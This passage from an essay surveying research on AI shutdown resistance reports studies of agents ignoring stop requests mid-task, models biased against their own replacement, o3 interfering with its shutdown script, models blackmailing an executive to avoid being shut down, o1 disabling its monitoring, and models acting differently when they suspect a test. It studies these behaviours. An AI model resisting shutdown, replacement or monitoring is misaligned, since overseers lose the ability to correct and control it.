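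Varying when the stop request arrives gives a rough test of the planning horizon. In the ten-step example, an agent has less reason to protect itself as its remaining work shrinks. On SWE-bench, failures instead rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, probably because the agent in the example earns something at every step, while a bug fix is worth nothing until it is finished. Suppose a finished fix is worth 10, and an agent that ignores a stop request has a 0.3 chance of being forcibly stopped at each step. The expected value of carrying on is 7 with one step left, but only 0.28 with ten steps left. When the request came late, models also wrote more often that they were nearly finished.

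The other two sources don't show the same rise. On Terminal-Bench, failures peaked around the middle and then fell to 1.9 per cent, largely because Qwen treated later requests as less suspicious. On SWE-chat, failures stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent.

One of the six requests told the agent that it had used 95 per cent of its token budget and should stop at once. This is the closest the study comes to testing how models behave when a fixed compute budget is running out. When the models couldn't check signatures, they ignored this request more than any other, in 21 per cent of tests on SWE-bench and 31 per cent on Terminal-Bench. They ignored an emergency halt from a human overseer in only 1 and 3 per cent, respectively. Some models treated the budget warning as a deadline despite the order to stop. In one case, Kimi explained that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran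 out.

### The effect of more reasoning

The 13 coin-game replies described earlier were too few to show how thinking time affects choices about survival. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about whether to replace an AI system with another that scored slightly higher on standard tests. Each model made every decision twice, first as the current system and then as its replacement. They counted a decision as biased if the model recommended against replacement in the first role but for it in the second.

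The share of biased decisions ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering. A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent, but it would argue against its own role just as often, which the tested models hardly ever did. Most models were more biased when the new system was less than 2 percentage points better, which made it easier to argue that the upgrade was not worth the trouble.

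For three models, the researchers compared versions or settings with different amounts of reasoning:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | 33.2% |

The first two rows are the better evidence because the researchers changed only a setting, whereas the two versions of Qwen3-30B also had different training. Reasoning doesn't remove the bias altogether. GPT-5.2 reasons before it answers and still made biased decisions 61 per cent of the time.

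*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that when Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether it would object to being turned off, it tended to say it had no such preference if it answered immediately. When it reasoned for longer, it more often expressed a wish to continue, but also expressed doubt that the wish was genuine. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3, by contrast, showed less self-preservation with longer reasoning.

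These results are easier to reconcile if reasoning moves a model away from its default response, as in the model of information costs described earlier. In the replacement test, a model may argue for its assigned role by default, and reasoning draws its attention to the scores. When asked about being turned off, Claude Sonnet 4 may by default give a denial learned in training, and reasoning produces a more complicated answer. If so, more computation could make a model either more or less protective of itself, depending on its default response. Three comparisons and a question about preferences are not enough to confirm this.

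A model's average rate of resistance also doesn't show how consistent it is. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

The same calculation works for a shutdown test if resisting counts as 1, complying counts as 0, and complying is treated as correct. If a model resists with probability p each time it faces the same test, its error is p, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence is 1 − p. Chin reports that in Palisade's early trials, o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 when it had one. Its incoherence was therefore 21 per cent without the instruction, when it resisted fairly consistently,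 and 93 per cent with it, when it resisted only occasionally.

Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models' errors were more incoherent on questions that took them longer to reason about. Such questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent. But when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may be a sign that an attempt has gone astray, rather than the cause of the incoherence.

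In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. Such inconsistency would make it hard to carry out a long plan to avoid shutdown. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of sticking to its plan at each step, it has only a 35 per cent chance of completing ten steps. Inconsistency matters much less if a single action is enough to avoid shutdown.

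### Telling a terminal goal from an instrumental one

An agent may resist shutdown to finish its task or because continuing to run is itself its goal. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, tries to distinguish the two cases using records of simulated agents' behavior. The agents move around a 10 × 10 grid with a goal square and a trap that shuts them down. One kind earns a point for every step it keeps running, so continuing to run is its terminal goal. The other earns rewards for a task and needs to keep running only to collect them.

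The method has four steps:

1. Record 100 steps of an agent's run, with seven features at each step, including its position, its reward and whether it is still on.
2. Train a quantum Boltzmann machine on these records. This is a statistical model that uses the mathematics of quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer. It represents the features with eight hidden units.
3. Divide the hidden units into two halves and compute the entropy of one half, S = −Tr(ρ log ρ). Here ρ is a matrix describing the state of that half, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The entropy is 0 if the half is in one definite state, and rises as its state becomes less certain.
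4. Classify the agent's goal as terminal if the entropy and three other measures exceed fixed thresholds, unless one of two filters finds that the agent is just moving in a repeating pattern.

The method classified every kind of agent correctly in the main test, which had 30 runs for each kind. Average entropy was 0.381 higher for agents with the terminal goal. Altman also created agents that assigned a weight between 0 and 1 to staying on, and entropy rose with the weight (a correlation of 0.93).

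The method did much worse on agents designed to be hard to classify. It misclassified 40 per cent of runs by a control agent with highly unpredictable behaviour, and between 40 and 75 per cent of runs by agents that imitated the terminal kind. If one agent in 20 had a terminal goal and the method misclassified 40 per cent of the rest, only about 12 per cent of the agents it flagged would have a terminal goal. The difference in entropy also nearly disappeared on a 50 × 50 grid. When Altman moved the trained model from the grid to a one-dimensional corridor without retraining it, the difference was slightly negative (−0.035). A separate test fed the grid records to a small language model and found no useful difference in its internal activity.

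The entropy measure also has a problem that these tests don't reveal. The paper's energy formula has no term connecting one hidden unit to another, so the units are independent for any given input, and the entropy of each half of them is the sum of the entropies of its four units. High entropy therefore means that the input pushes the units only weakly towards a definite state, whereas Altman takes it as a sign that the two halves are closely linked. The difference between the two kinds of agent may come from something as simple as where they go and how much reward they collect.

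Any method that uses only a record of behaviour also cannot distinguish between two agents that behave identically, because their records are the same and must get the same score. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need something like the offer to replace the chess robot.

### Five explanations for the same behaviour

According to the instrumental explanation, a model resists shutdown because it works out that stopping would prevent it from finishing its task. The DeepMind team's results fit this, since the models complied once they had finished. So do the responses to the ShutdownMod request with the message that someone had cancelled the task and would not use the agents' changes. Models ignored this request less often than any other request in all three sources. A model whose goal was simply to keep running would have had as much reason to resist in these cases as in the others.

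A habit of finishing tasks, learned in training, would produce much the same pattern without any reasoning about shutdown. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing shutdown with obstacles that wouldn't stop the model from running, such as a locked file. If a model tried equally hard to get around both, the habit would be enough to explain its resistance to shutdown. None of the experiments above includes this comparison.

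The replacement decisions in Migliarini and colleagues' test are harder to explain as instrumental reasoning. The new system was better at the work, so a model choosing only on performance should have recommended it in both roles. A model that thought the switch would be too disruptive should have rejected it in both. Some models instead changed their recommendation with their role, but they may have been arguing for whichever side the prompt assigned them. The researchers also asked the models to decide as neutral judges, which helps to rule out ordinary caution. To rule out advocacy, they could ask a model to represent a company that sells one of the two systems. Bias fell when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the model and rose when it described the successor as a competitor, which fits the earlier evidence that a model's choices depend on what it counts as itself.

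Anthropic's blackmail experiment has a similar result. In a fictional company, a model reads emails revealing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Most models still blackmailed the executive when Anthropic gave them no explicit goal and said that the replacement would have the same priorities. Some wrote that they did not trust this assurance. That distrust would give even an agent that cared only about the work a reason to resist. Others immediately wrote about the importance of self-preservation, which sounds more like imitation.

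Models learn from human writing, much of it about people and fictional machines trying to survive. If this is the source of the behaviour, training on different stories should change it. Chin reports that the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent when Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. Because the training combined the two, the stories may not account for the whole drop. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human writing about protecting others, or may be averse to harming other agents. Protecting another model doesn't keep the first one running, so the classic argument explains this behaviour only if the other model is useful to the first one's goal.

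Ambiguous instructions explain a large part of the resistance in Palisade's experiment, since clearer ones reduced it so much. This doesn't rule out instrumental reasoning, because a model might see that staying on would help it finish its task and still give more weight to a direct order. In that case, the experiments with clearer instructions measure how strongly the model's reason to continue competes with other considerations, and a stronger goal might lead it to resist. Chin reports that when Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 model a goal and strong instructions to pursue it, the model tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent of tests, compared with below 1 per cent without the strong instructions.

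A model may resist more or less than it otherwise would when its reasoning suggests that it is being tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in some runs of the DeepMind team's basic version of the maths experiment, and in a third of those runs its reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It failed far less often when instructed in advance to allow shutdown, but the same idea appeared in 89 per cent of those failures. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real.

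Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The tests based on real developer conversations scored 0.79 on average, almost the same as genuine transcripts (0.81), while those based on benchmarks scored at least 0.95. Yet the failure rate was 1.4 per cent on the developer conversations, between the rates for SWE-bench (0.8 per cent) and Terminal-Bench (3.6 per cent). The three sources also differ in their tasks, software and scoring, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a model suspecting that it is being tested. Isolating it would require changing what a model believes about being tested while keeping the task, request and available actions the same.
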